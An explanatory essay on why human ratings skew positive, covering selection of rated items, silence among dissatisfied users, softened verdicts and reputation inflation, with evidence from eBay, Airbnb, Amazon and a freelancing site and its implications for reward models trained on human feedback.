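# Why people give more positive than negative ratings, and what this does to reward models trained on them

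## What the positive skew is, and why its cause matters

People usually give more positive ratings than negative ones. This skew appears in patients' reports on their treatment and in the feedback people give to computer programs they are teaching. It matters because developers train AI systems on human ratings, and skewed ratings can mislead the training. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls the pattern "asymmetry bias". The paper surveys 141 publications on human feedback for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

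### Where the term comes from

The passage on asymmetry bias is a few sentences long and relies on three references. Two concern people who trained software agents (programs that choose actions) by rewarding and punishing them. The third, *A Catalog of Biases in Questionnaires* (Choi and Pak, 2005), sorts 48 kinds of bias in public health surveys. Metz and colleagues infer from these references that the same sort of bias should appear when people rate the outputs of current AI systems. That is a reasonable expectation, but they support it with no counts of thumbs or star ratings for any chatbot.

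Of the two references on agents, Knox and Stone (2012) supports the claim better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they found that 45 of 46 trainers in their own earlier experiments gave more reward than punishment. The other paper, which the survey cites for the word "asymmetry", is *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal. It is about a difference in meaning: negative feedback concerns both what the agent has just done and what it should do next. The relevant count comes from an earlier study of 18 people teaching a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) reported it as a "positive bias" in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, and Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis, which has the same main title, presented it under "An Asymmetric Use of Rewards". So the word seems to have first described the count,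 then the difference in meaning, and then the count again in the 2024 survey.

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback for text-generating systems, calls the positive skew "positivity bias". *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) calls it "reward positivity".

"Positive skew" means that positive ratings outnumber negative ones. It is a safer term than the names containing "bias", because a count of ratings alone can't establish bias. If most restaurants in a town are good, honest diners will give mostly good ratings without making any error. "Asymmetry bias" fits only the part of the skew that does not reflect the quality of what people rate, which may be all of it, some of it or none. The kitchen study gives reason to suspect that some of its skew was bias, since most players already favoured praise in the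 first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly.

A positive skew describes the ratings people give, and neither of two similarly named findings from psychology implies it. Negativity bias means that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, so an insult hurts more than a compliment of the same size pleases. The same person can show both this bias and a positive skew, since someone may brood for days over a rude waiter and never leave a review. Positivity bias in learning means that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad, which concerns how much they learn from a result rather than how they rate it.

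### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

A rating is a verdict on one item by itself, such as a thumbs-up, a star count or a number on a scale. A comparison is a judgement of which of two or more items is better. Fernandes and colleagues illustrate ratings with a machine translation scored 0.7, and comparisons with two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, of which the judge prefers the first. Only ratings can have a positive skew in the sense of more positive verdicts than negative ones. In a comparison of two items, every win for one is a loss for the other, so wins cannot outnumber losses.

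Ratings are easy to collect and use, but Fernandes and colleagues point to some weaknesses. People find it hard to express their opinion of a complicated piece of work as a single number, and the numbers may not distinguish between outputs of similar quality. A person who sees a text on its own may also fail to think of better alternatives, and so mistakenly label it high-quality. Developers have relied so heavily on comparisons to train chatbots that, as Metz and colleagues note, many people equate learning from human feedback with learning from comparisons. But the feedback buttons under a chatbot's answers typically collect ratings.

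Either kind of judgement usually reaches the AI system through a reward model. People judge a sample of the system's outputs, and developers train the reward model on those judgements to predict how favourably a person would judge any given output. The system then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

A reward model can score outputs that no person has seen, so people don't have to judge everything the system does. But it also reproduces errors in their judgements. If raters mark a certain kind of bad answer as good, the reward model will predict high scores for answers of that kind, and the system will learn to produce more of them.

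### A simple model of a rating

Five things determine what rating, if any, a person gives. The first three add up to an inner score $s$:

$$s = q + l + d$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the item. The rater's leniency, $l$, is a tendency to rate higher than the item deserves, and it is the same for every item that person rates. The distortion, $d$, varies with the item. The rater then turns the inner score into one of the options on offer, and the cut-points of the scale decide which. A pair of thumbs has one cut-point: above it the rater presses up, below it down. A five-star scale has four. Finally, the rater answers with some probability $p$ and otherwise leaves no rating at all. (Random error also plays a part, but it pushes ratings in both directions, and the model ignores it.)

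Quality, $q$, is the hardest term to define. An expert can judge a sum or a translation against a fixed standard, but matters of taste may have no such standard, and Metz and colleagues concede that a "true" reward function may not exist for them. In those cases $q$ has to mean the rater's private opinion, and $l$ and $d$ make up the gap between that opinion and what the rater reports.

The parts do different kinds of damage. On a five-star scale with cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, an inner score of 3.2 becomes three stars. If every rater has a leniency of 1, items of quality 2 and 3 get three and four stars. Leniency has added a constant offset to both ratings, and the items stay in the right order. But items of quality 4 and 5 both get five stars, because that is the highest rating available. This loss of distinctions at the top is called a ceiling effect. If leniency differs between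 raters, items lower on the scale can also end up in the wrong order. For example, a generous rater with a leniency of 1 gives four stars to an item of quality 3, while a strict rater with a leniency of 0 gives three stars to an item of quality 3.4.

A distortion can erase the difference between two items even when neither rating reaches the top of the scale. A rater who pities weak work might add 2 to an item of quality 1 and nothing to an item of quality 3, so both get three stars.

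The remaining two parts can produce a positive skew even when $l$ and $d$ are zero. If the scale has a low cutoff for a favourable answer, middling items get favourable ratings. And if pleased people answer more often than displeased ones, the collected ratings skew positive even though every one is sincere. Survey researchers use the term non-response for the missing ratings of people who had an opinion but did not give it.

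### Eight hundred thumbs out of a thousand

Suppose a company puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its chatbot's answers and collects 1,000 ratings, 800 of them positive. At least three different situations would produce that result.

- The raters are honest, users respond equally often whether or not they are satisfied, and 80% of the answers are good.
- Only 60% of the answers are good, but raters forgive half of the bad ones. The 600 good answers get a thumbs-up, and so do 200 of the 400 bad ones.
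- Only 60% of the answers are good and the raters are honest, but 8% of satisfied users respond and only 3% of dissatisfied ones do. Out of every 1,000 answers shown, the 600 good ones bring in 48 thumbs-up and the 400 bad ones bring in 12 thumbs-down, and 48 out of 60 is again 80%.

A mixture of causes can also produce this result. If 60% of the answers are good, raters forgive a quarter of the bad ones, and users who mean to press up respond about 1.7 times as often as users who mean to press down, 800 out of 1,000 ratings will again be positive. We observe one number but have at least three unknowns: the share of good answers, the share of bad ones that raters forgive, and the ratio of the response rates. Collecting a million ratings instead of a thousand would measure the 80% more precisely, but wouldn't help determine the unknowns.

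What helps is information from outside the ratings. Metz and colleagues observe that bias is difficult to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, and suggest comparing the feedback with a reference set, that is, with items whose quality the researchers already know. In the thumbs example the company could slip 1,000 answers that it knows to be good and 1,000 that it knows to be bad into the normal traffic, and record every thumb they attract. Assume that 6% of users respond in the situations where satisfaction makes no difference to responding. The three situations then come apart:

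| Situation | Good answers among all those shown | Bad answers among the 800 thumbs-up | Thumbs on 1,000 known good answers | Thumbs on 1,000 known bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters, mostly good answers | 80% | 0 | 60 up | 60 down |
| Raters forgive half the bad answers | 60% | 200 | 60 up | 30 up, 30 down |
| Dissatisfied users respond less often | 60% | 0 | 80 up | 30 down |

The right remedy depends on the cause. If raters are honest and most answers are good, there is nothing to correct. If dissatisfied users keep quiet, each rating is accurate but the proportions are wrong, so the company can try to get ratings from the silent users or weight the ratings to account for different response rates. Dividing the 800 thumbs-up by an 8% response rate and the 200 thumbs-down by a 3% response rate gives 10,000 satisfied users and about 6,667 dissatisfied ones, which recovers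 the true satisfaction rate of 60%. If raters forgive bad answers, a quarter of the thumbs-up are on answers that did not deserve them, and the company needs more candid ratings or some way to find those answers.

Correcting for the wrong cause of the skew can do harm. If raters were honest and equally willing to rate good and bad answers, weighting their ratings for non-response would make a system with 80% good answers look like one with 60%. Applied to the forgiving raters, the same weights would also give 60%. That figure would happen to be correct, but a reward model trained on the weighted ratings would still learn from 200 bad answers rated thumbs-up. Urging honest raters to be stricter may also lead them to mark down answers they like.

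Patient surveys, like chatbot ratings, can skew positive. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, a review of ways to ask patients about their care, gives several possible causes: non-response, poorly worded items, and acquiescence, a tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the question. According to the review, little is known about why patients don't respond, though some evidence links non-response to the severity of their illness. A hospital that gets mostly positive replies therefore can't tell from them alone whether it is treating people well.

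The positive skew has four main explanations, and more than one can apply to the same set of ratings. The ratings may be honest but come from a selected sample, because people mostly choose things they expect to like and those who are disappointed may not leave a rating. Raters with a low opinion of something may rate it higher than they think it deserves. The form of the question may produce the skew, through its wording, the options it offers or the ease of saying yes. Finally, people who rate a learner may use praise to teach, so that a positive rating is meant to encourage the learner's future behavior as well as to judge what it just did.

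## Raters are honest, but the sample is selected

The simplest explanation of the positive skew is that people rate honestly and were pleased with most of what they rate. In the rating model above, leniency and distortion would then be zero, and the skew would come from quality, $q$, and the probability of answering, $p$.

### Good experiences are more common

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that people everywhere use positive words more often than negative ones, and in more varied ways. Word counts from large collections of text have since supported it. One possible reason is that people encounter more good things than bad ones, and so talk about them more.

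Unkelbach, Koch and Alves (2021) argue in *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias* that good things are more frequent than bad ones, and that bad things are more varied. A bad soup can be too salty, too thin, cold or burnt, while good soups are rather alike. One reason good things are more frequent is that people repeat what pleased them and drop what didn't. Suppose a town has five good restaurants and five bad ones. A newcomer tries each of them once and then eats only at the good ones. If she honestly rates her first 50 meals, 45 of her ratings (90%) will be positive, even though half the town's restaurants are bad.

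The evidence from words is weaker than this argument, because people may choose positive words out of politeness, just as they may soften their ratings. People also report good moods more often than bad ones, but politeness may affect those reports too.

People may lean slightly towards approval even when they know little or nothing about an item. In the 1990s the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson modelled liking and disliking as two separate responses. They proposed that the positive response is a little stronger when people have little or no information, and called this the positivity offset. Someone who feels mildly favourable towards a neutral item and says so has reported their opinion accurately, but the rating is slightly lenient if it was meant to measure the item against a fixed standard.

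Mostly positive ratings are compatible with negativity bias, because the bias concerns how much each event weighs, while a tally of ratings only counts events. *Negativity Bias*, an In-Mind article for general readers, points out that losing $10 hurts more than gaining $10 pleases. But suppose someone has 90 good experiences worth +1 each and 10 bad ones worth −3 each. 90% of this person's ratings are still positive. Cacioppo and Berntson's model also contains both tendencies, since the positive response starts higher and the negative response grows faster as the evidence gets stronger.

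Unkelbach and colleagues think the greater frequency of good things may explain why bad ones weigh more. Uneventful trips to the dentist are so alike that nobody dwells on them, but bad experiences tend to differ from one another, so people pay more attention to them, as Koch told Chicago Booth. In a dissertation on how people form impressions of each other, Zorn similarly found that negative traits are more varied than positive ones, which makes them more informative to someone deciding whom to date. If rarity is the cause, good things should have more force wherever they are rarer, as In-Mind concludes. Negativity bias also fails to appear in some learning tasks, in which people come to like or dislike something neutral because it appears with something pleasant or unpleasant. That would be surprising if bad things always had more force.

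### People rate what they chose

The newcomer in the restaurant example learned by trial and error. Buyers also select in advance, using descriptions, samples and reputation, and this alone raises ratings. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) describes the effect with a small model. In the model, a person's opinion of a product is its quality plus a taste term, which is normally distributed around zero across people. People buy the product only if their opinion of it is high enough to justify the price.

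Suppose opinions in the whole population average 3 stars, with a standard deviation of 1, and only people whose opinion is above 3 buy. The average among buyers is then about 3.8, even though nobody has exaggerated. Real buyers can only guess how much they will like something. If people buy when their guess is above average, and the guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with later opinions, the average among buyers is about 3.4. The effect gets smaller as guesses become less accurate, and disappears only if they are unrelated to later opinions.

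Hu and colleagues collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos in 2005. The average rating was close to 4 stars in each category, and between 72% and 78% of the reviews gave four or five stars. The distribution was J-shaped, with many five-star reviews, a smaller number of one-star reviews and few in between. The rating distributions of about 90% of products with at least 20 reviews failed a statistical test for having a single peak. Columbia Business School reports that Oded Netzer and co-authors later analysed hundreds of millions of reviews and found that many were extreme and most were positive.

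According to Hu and colleagues, two kinds of selection produce the J-shaped distribution of ratings. People who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, so there are more five-star ratings than one-star ratings. Among those who do buy, people with strong opinions are more willing to write a review, which leaves few ratings in the middle. Hu and colleagues call this the "brag-or-moan" model.

To see what ratings would look like without either kind of selection, they gave a randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Only 3% of the students' ratings were five-star and 7% were one-star, while on Amazon almost half were five-star and 17% were one-star. The students' average was 0.12 above the midpoint of the scale and Amazon's was 0.54 above it, so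 the excess was nearly four-fifths smaller among the students.

That result is the best evidence for the selection account, but it comes from 60 students and one CD. The CD's rating on Amazon was also well below the averages for books and films, so there was less skew to remove than usual. Because the students hadn't chosen the CD and nearly all of them answered, the comparison removes the effects of choice and silence together and can't show how large each was. The students also said how willing they would be to post their rating on Amazon, and those who felt more passionate about it were more willing (a correlation of 0.62). This suggests that silence played some part, although the students were only reporting what they would do.

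Whether ratings from people who chose to buy a product are misleading depends on who uses them. A fan deciding whether to buy a singer's new album should listen to other buyers, who probably have similar tastes. A radio station that used the same buyers' ratings to estimate how much its whole audience would like the album would get too high a figure.

### Silence among the dissatisfied

The effect of silence follows a simple rule. If a share $g$ of people are satisfied, satisfied people answer at a rate $r_+$, and dissatisfied people answer at a rate $r_-$, then

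$$\frac{\text{positive ratings}}{\text{negative ratings}} = \frac{g}{1-g} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

Ratings are biased when satisfied and dissatisfied people respond at different rates. This difference is hard to measure because the opinions of people who don't respond are unknown. A low response rate alone doesn't cause bias. Even if only 2% of people respond, the balance of ratings is right on average as long as satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to respond.

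Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, found a way to estimate those opinions on eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other. They studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive.

Their method combines one partner's silence with the other partner's comments. The buyer stayed silent about 26% of the time when the seller posted positive feedback, and about 70% of the time when the seller posted negative feedback. So silence was more common where a trade had gone badly for the other side. Dellarocas and Wood wrote an equation for the probability of each possible pattern, such as a positive comment from the buyer and silence from the seller. They then estimated the unknown satisfaction and response rates by looking for the values that made the observed patterns most likely.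 Their most detailed version also used the timing of the comments and allowed one partner's comment to affect the other's behaviour.

It gave these estimates for buyers whose seller had not yet posted feedback. The last column is the share of buyers multiplied by the chance of posting.

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of posting | Ratings per 1,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% | 534 positive |
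| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% | 5 neutral |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% | 6 negative |

About 98% of these ratings were positive, although only 79% of the buyers were satisfied. Nearly all the unreported dissatisfaction was mild. The share of positive ratings rose a little further after sellers posted positive feedback, because this made satisfied buyers more likely to respond and mildly dissatisfied ones less likely.

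The figure of 79% for very dissatisfied buyers is uncertain because it rests on fewer than 200 negative comments. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 97%, and a simpler version of the model gives 41%. The estimated share of satisfied buyers changes less between versions, and is 81.5% in the simpler one. But both versions assume that traders either report their experience truthfully or say nothing, and Dellarocas and Wood prove that without such restrictions the counts can't determine the answer. If some mildly disappointed buyers posted positive feedback to be kind, the model couldn't detect it, so its estimates of how many traders stayed silent depend on the others having been honest.

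Buyers' silence may not always have meant that the seller had disappointed them. About four-fifths of the sellers' negative comments concerned buyers who never paid, and some of those buyers may have stayed silent because they had dropped the purchase.

Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis looked at whether buyers came back to eBay, rather than relying on what they said. They scored sellers by the share of all their sales that brought positive feedback. If two sellers each make 100 sales and get no negative feedback, but one gets 80 positive ratings and the other gets 50, they score 80% and 50%. The usual measure would give both 100%. Buyers were more likely to return after dealing with high-scoring sellers, which suggests that buyers who left no feedback were often disappointed. Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015), in *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, add that eBay's search matched buyers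 and sellers better when it used this score.

Ratings can be informative even when many unhappy people don't leave one. For example, a seller with 97% positive feedback may be a poor one if most others have 99%. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) used eBay's own records and a survey to fit a model of how buyers learn about sellers. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type was above 95%, despite the bias in the ratings.

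### When the angry speak most

When some people don't leave ratings, the ones collected can also be too negative. Very dissatisfied eBay buyers seem to have been at least as likely to post ratings as satisfied ones, though the estimate is too uncertain to confirm this. One-star ratings of the CD were more than twice as common on Amazon as among the students. Complaints were still a minority on both sites, because few eBay buyers were very dissatisfied and many of the CD's Amazon reviewers were fans.

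Complaints could carry more weight where few people leave reviews. Fradkin and colleagues report that 31% of TripAdvisor ratings were five stars, compared with 44% on Expedia and about 75% on Airbnb. By their rough estimate, 3% of Expedia bookings led to a review, while about two-thirds of the Airbnb stays they studied did. If the few guests who review on Expedia are mostly those with extreme experiences, its ratings may be too low. The comparison doesn't prove this, because guests may expect different things from a hotel and a stranger's flat, and fake reviews may have lowered TripAdvisor's ratings.

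Traders on eBay often posted good feedback in return for good feedback. *Engineering Trust* (2012), a study of the redesign of eBay's feedback system, warns that removing every opportunity for this could have made bad trades over-reported instead of under-reported. So even when ratings are mostly positive, we can't assume that the people who didn't leave a rating were less happy.

### Asking people who stayed silent

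If ratings skew positive only because some people don't leave one, they should become less positive as more people respond, and the skew should disappear once everyone does. If people's choice of items also contributes, removing the skew would also require handing out the items at random, as Hu and colleagues did with the CD. Neither step would remove a skew that exists because most of the items are good.

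An Airbnb experiment tested whether guests who don't leave reviews are less satisfied than those who do. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market*, analysed about 655,000 listings from April 2014 to May 2016. Each listing had no reviews yet, and a guest had stayed there but not reviewed it within about eight or nine days. Airbnb randomly assigned the listings to two groups. Guests in one group got an email reminding them to review, while those in the other got a reminder that also offered a $25 coupon for doing so. The coupon raised the share of guests who reviewed from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars.

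The average of 4.41 mixes reviews that guests would have written anyway with those the coupon brought in. Subtracting the results for guests who weren't offered the coupon from the results for those who were gives the ratings in the extra reviews, as long as the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway.

| Rating | Reviews without the coupon | Extra reviews with the coupon |
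|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 63% | 49% |
| Four stars | 28% | 36% |
| Three stars | 6% | 11% |
| Two stars | 2% | 2% |
| One star | 2% | 2% |

The extra reviews average about 4.3 stars, so the guests who needed a coupon were only slightly less satisfied. About 85% of them gave four or five stars, compared with 91% of those who reviewed without one. Three- and four-star ratings made up 47% of the extra reviews and 34% of the reviews without a coupon, which fits the eBay estimate that mild disappointment keeps people from leaving feedback.

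Still, 63% of guests didn't review even when Airbnb offered them a coupon, and they may have been unhappier than the rest. They would have to average about 2.2 stars to bring the average for all guests down to 3, the midpoint of the scale. That would make them far more dissatisfied than the guests who responded to the coupon. If they were like those guests instead, the overall average would be about 4.3. So getting a rating from every guest would probably have left most of the skew in place.

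Fradkin and colleagues have other evidence that most Airbnb stays went well. Airbnb asked guests who were writing a review whether they would recommend the listing, and it never showed the answers on the site. More than 97% said they would. These answers leave out guests who wrote no review, but they make it unlikely that many reviewers were unhappy but still gave good public ratings. The researchers also estimated that 56% of bad experiences produced no negative review text, mainly because guests often don't write reviews, and unhappy guests were even less likely to. This lowered the overall share of negative reviews by less than one percentage point, because so few guests had a bad experience.

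The size of the effect therefore varies a lot. Most of the skew disappeared in the CD experiment, where students rated something they hadn't chosen. The eBay model reduces 99% positive feedback to 79% satisfied buyers, a big correction that still leaves a strong skew. The Airbnb coupon barely changed the average. These results may differ because who chooses a product often matters more than who leaves a rating, since Airbnb's guests had picked their own accommodation and the students had not picked the CD. However, a single experiment with 60 students is weak evidence for that.

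Selection can't easily explain every case. The people who taught the kitchen robot hadn't picked it for its skill, and most favoured praise even before it behaved correctly. In the Airbnb experiment, Fradkin and Holtz found that reviews written for a coupon came from worse stays than other reviews with the same number of stars. If all guests had used the same standard and reported honestly, equal ratings should have meant equally good stays. The coupon may have made guests more generous, or it may have attracted guests who already were. Either way, some of those ratings were higher than other guests would have given for the same stay.

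## Raters soften bad verdicts

Some raters give an item a higher rating than they think it deserves. In the example of the thousand thumbs, they press thumbs-up on an answer they think is bad. In the rating model, their distortion, $d$, is large for bad items and close to zero for good ones. The usual explanation is that they want to avoid starting a quarrel or hurting the person who receives the verdict.

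### Keeping quiet about bad news

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they had no part in causing it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger, or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

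People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if they had been lost. Each card carried good or bad news, of high or low importance. In every city except Madrid, people returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important. The finders had little reason to fear blame from a stranger, so some may have wanted to spare the recipient. Others may have found it more rewarding to deliver good news.

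Psychologists disagree about whether people who are reluctant to deliver bad news are protecting the recipient or themselves. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, adds that researchers often confuse this question with whether the reluctance is a display for the recipient or a private discomfort. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. In the scenario, the friend then asked about the score in person, by text message or by email.

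On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' average reluctance to share the score was 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. How the friend got in touch made no difference, and Dibble takes this as a sign of private discomfort. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than the self-protective fears did. With the other fears held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in fear of distressing the friend went with a rise of 0.79 in reluctance, compared with 0.12 for fear of blame. Fear of making a bad impression was not reliably linked to reluctance.

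This is good evidence of how people feel, but weaker evidence of what they do. Earlier experiments that measured behaviour had mostly pointed to self-protection. In one from 1999, people distorted bad news less by email than face to face. Both results can be right if people feel equally uncomfortable in either setting but act on the discomfort more in person. Dibble's scenario also gave the messenger little to fear, because a friend who fails an exam can hardly blame the person who saw the score. Raters have more reason to protect themselves, because they decide the bad verdict as well as deliver it.

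### Criticism that people would have welcomed

People who withhold criticism out of concern for someone can be wrong about what that person wants. In *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), a survey-taker had food or lipstick on their face, and only 2.6% of participants mentioned it. In five further experiments with 1,984 people, those who could give criticism underestimated how much others wanted to hear it. A 2020 poster by Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues puts the gap at about half a standard deviation across ten situations. The gap was larger in more serious situations, such as being rude to colleagues, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*.

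People's main error was underestimating how useful their criticism would be to the other person. Asking them to imagine being in the other person's place, or to imagine someone else delivering the criticism, made their estimates more accurate but still too low. In a public-speaking contest with prize money, speakers who got less constructive criticism improved less.

Most of this concerns silence rather than false praise. Someone who says nothing about the lipstick hasn't called it attractive. But the same reluctance could lead people to give false praise when they have to answer, as on a form with a required rating.

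An independent replication would also be useful because other researchers have accused one of the four authors, Francesca Gino, of using fabricated data in some of her other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors document where their data came from, covers this paper in *Living #5*. Inclusion isn't evidence of a fault, since the project covers her joint work in general.

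### Ratings that decide someone's pay

Managers usually can't skip an appraisal to avoid giving a bad rating, so leniency is an old problem in workplaces. In 1951 Erwin Taylor and Robert Wherry predicted that managers would give higher ratings when the ratings were used to decide pay or promotion than when they were used only for research or training. About half of the later experiments supported the prediction, and about half contradicted it.

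*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments, with a total sample of 57,775, that varied what raters believed their ratings were for. Ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions were higher by 0.25 standard deviations on average, or 0.32 after correcting for the unreliability of such ratings. If ratings are normally distributed and 20% of employees score below a pass mark when the ratings are for research, the uncorrected difference implies that only about 14% would score below it when the ratings affect pay.

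The experimenters changed the purpose of the ratings, so better work can't easily explain the gap. But the gap measures only the extra leniency managers show when ratings have consequences. They may have been lenient in the research ratings too, and any leniency common to both conditions cancels out.

The effect varied a lot between studies. By the estimate of Jawahar and Williams, true effects could range from −0.46, which would mean harsher ratings when pay is at stake, to 1.11. Some of the variation followed a pattern (these figures include the correction):

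| Kind of study | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| In real workplaces and other field settings | 0.41 |
| In laboratories | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |

The laboratory figure comes from only six studies, but it makes sense, because a student who rates a stranger "for promotion" knows that nobody will be promoted.

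The experiments don't show why managers were lenient. Jawahar and Williams mention several possible reasons, including avoiding a confrontation, getting a subordinate a pay rise and motivating someone who is doing badly. Only the first is about the manager's own comfort.

### Fear of revenge

Retaliation is easier to isolate than the other motives because a website can remove the opportunity for it. Airbnb guests and hosts review each other, and the site used to publish each review immediately, so a host could answer a guest's bad review with a bad review of the guest. In a 2014 experiment, Airbnb hid reviews from some pairs until both people had written one or the deadline had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and the exchange of favours, and lowered ratings.

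Ratings fell only slightly when guests and hosts had to write a review before they could see the other's. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that the average rating from guests fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. Reviews with negative text became more common, by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. But one-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, because fewer guests took revenge on hosts who had criticised them. Letting people see the other's review first had therefore produced some undeserved bad ratings as well as undeserved good ones. The new rule also led more people to write reviews, so part of the change may reflect who reviewed.

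Fear of revenge thus explains very little of the positive skew on Airbnb. Only a few guests gave higher ratings than their private opinion would justify. Fradkin and colleagues found that 6% of guests who told Airbnb confidentially that they wouldn't recommend a listing still gave it five stars.

### What employers told the website in private

The best evidence on softened ratings comes from *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), which uses records from a website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. Holtz and Fradkin identify the site as Upwork. Employers and freelancers rated each other publicly, and neither could see the other's rating before giving their own. For a time, the site also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised to keep the answer from freelancers and other employers.

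| Would you hire this freelancer again? | Share of employers | Of these, gave a public score above 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

In the last two rows combined, about a quarter of the employers who leaned against rehiring gave a nearly perfect public score, and about half gave roughly four stars or more. Employers almost never approved privately and gave a bad public score. Random error would have produced both kinds of mismatch.

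These employers still account for only about 5% of the nearly perfect scores, because 85% of employers were satisfied. If no dissatisfied employer had given a nearly perfect score, the share of such scores would have fallen from about 81% to 77%. Softening therefore contributed little to the skew in these ratings, but it hid much of the dissatisfaction. The public scores could show whether most jobs went well, but anyone looking only for scores below four stars would have missed about half of the bad jobs.

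An employer can honestly praise a freelancer but not want to rehire them, for example because they charge too much. Filippas and colleagues checked whether employers had misunderstood the question and concluded that they hadn't. Some of the private answers may also have been too positive, which would make the true gap larger.

### Higher scores or better work?

The average public score on the site rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues could get records over time. They call a rise in scores "reputation inflation" when it happens because raters lower their standards and give the same quality of work a higher score.

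Public scores could have risen because employers' standards fell or because the work improved. Weak freelancers may have left, and the site may have got better at matching people with jobs. Comparing public scores with the same employers' private scores can separate the two explanations. In June 2014 the site replaced its private question with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the employer was to recommend the freelancer. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. If better work had caused the rise, private scores should have risen too.

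The private scores covered only nine months, so Filippas and colleagues used written reviews to study the decade-long rise in public ratings. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. Between early 2006 and early 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the text rose only to 4.25. By this measure, about a third of the increase reflected more satisfied employers and two-thirds reflected lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

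The estimated share of the rise due to lower standards depends on the method. It was at least 35–45% in an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), and more than half in the 2020 version. If employers' language also became more generous, as when "good" turns into "great", the method underestimates the inflation.

### How the ratchet works

Once most scores are high, an ordinary score harms the person who receives it. In early 2007, four stars was above the freelancing site's average, so it would have helped a typical freelancer. By May 2016 it was far below the average and would have made the same freelancer look bad. An employer who thought the work was ordinary but didn't want to damage the freelancer's prospects now had to give almost five stars. Each such rating raised the average slightly, which made the next four-star rating more harmful. The rise slows near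 the top because nobody can give more than five stars.

Part of this is a change in what the stars mean. If everyone knows that five stars mean "no complaints", an employer who gives five for ordinary work deceives nobody. But Holtz and Fradkin point out that newcomers may not know this. Giving five stars for ordinary work also leaves no higher rating for outstanding work, and this ceiling effect arises even though no single employer has moved far from what others do.

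Filippas and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why employers lie at all. It has only two ratings, good and bad. An employer who received bad work gains a benefit $b$ from saying so, such as the satisfaction of being honest. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's future pay by $\Delta w$, and employer $i$ bears a fraction $c_i$ of that loss, through guilt or through the freelancer's complaints. The employer gives an honest bad rating if

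$$b > c_i \, \Delta w$$

The loss of pay depends on how honest other employers are. Suppose that half of the freelancers succeed at 80% of their jobs and the other half at 20%, and that employers pay according to the chance of success they infer from the freelancer's last rating. If a share $p$ of employers report bad work honestly, the model gives

$$\Delta w = \frac{0.09}{0.5 - 0.25p}$$

where 1 is the value of a successful job. The loss is 0.36 if everyone is honest and 0.18 if nobody is. Now let $b$ be 0.09 and let the fractions $c_i$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The market settles where 40% of employers report bad work honestly. Only half of all jobs succeed, but 80% of the ratings are good.

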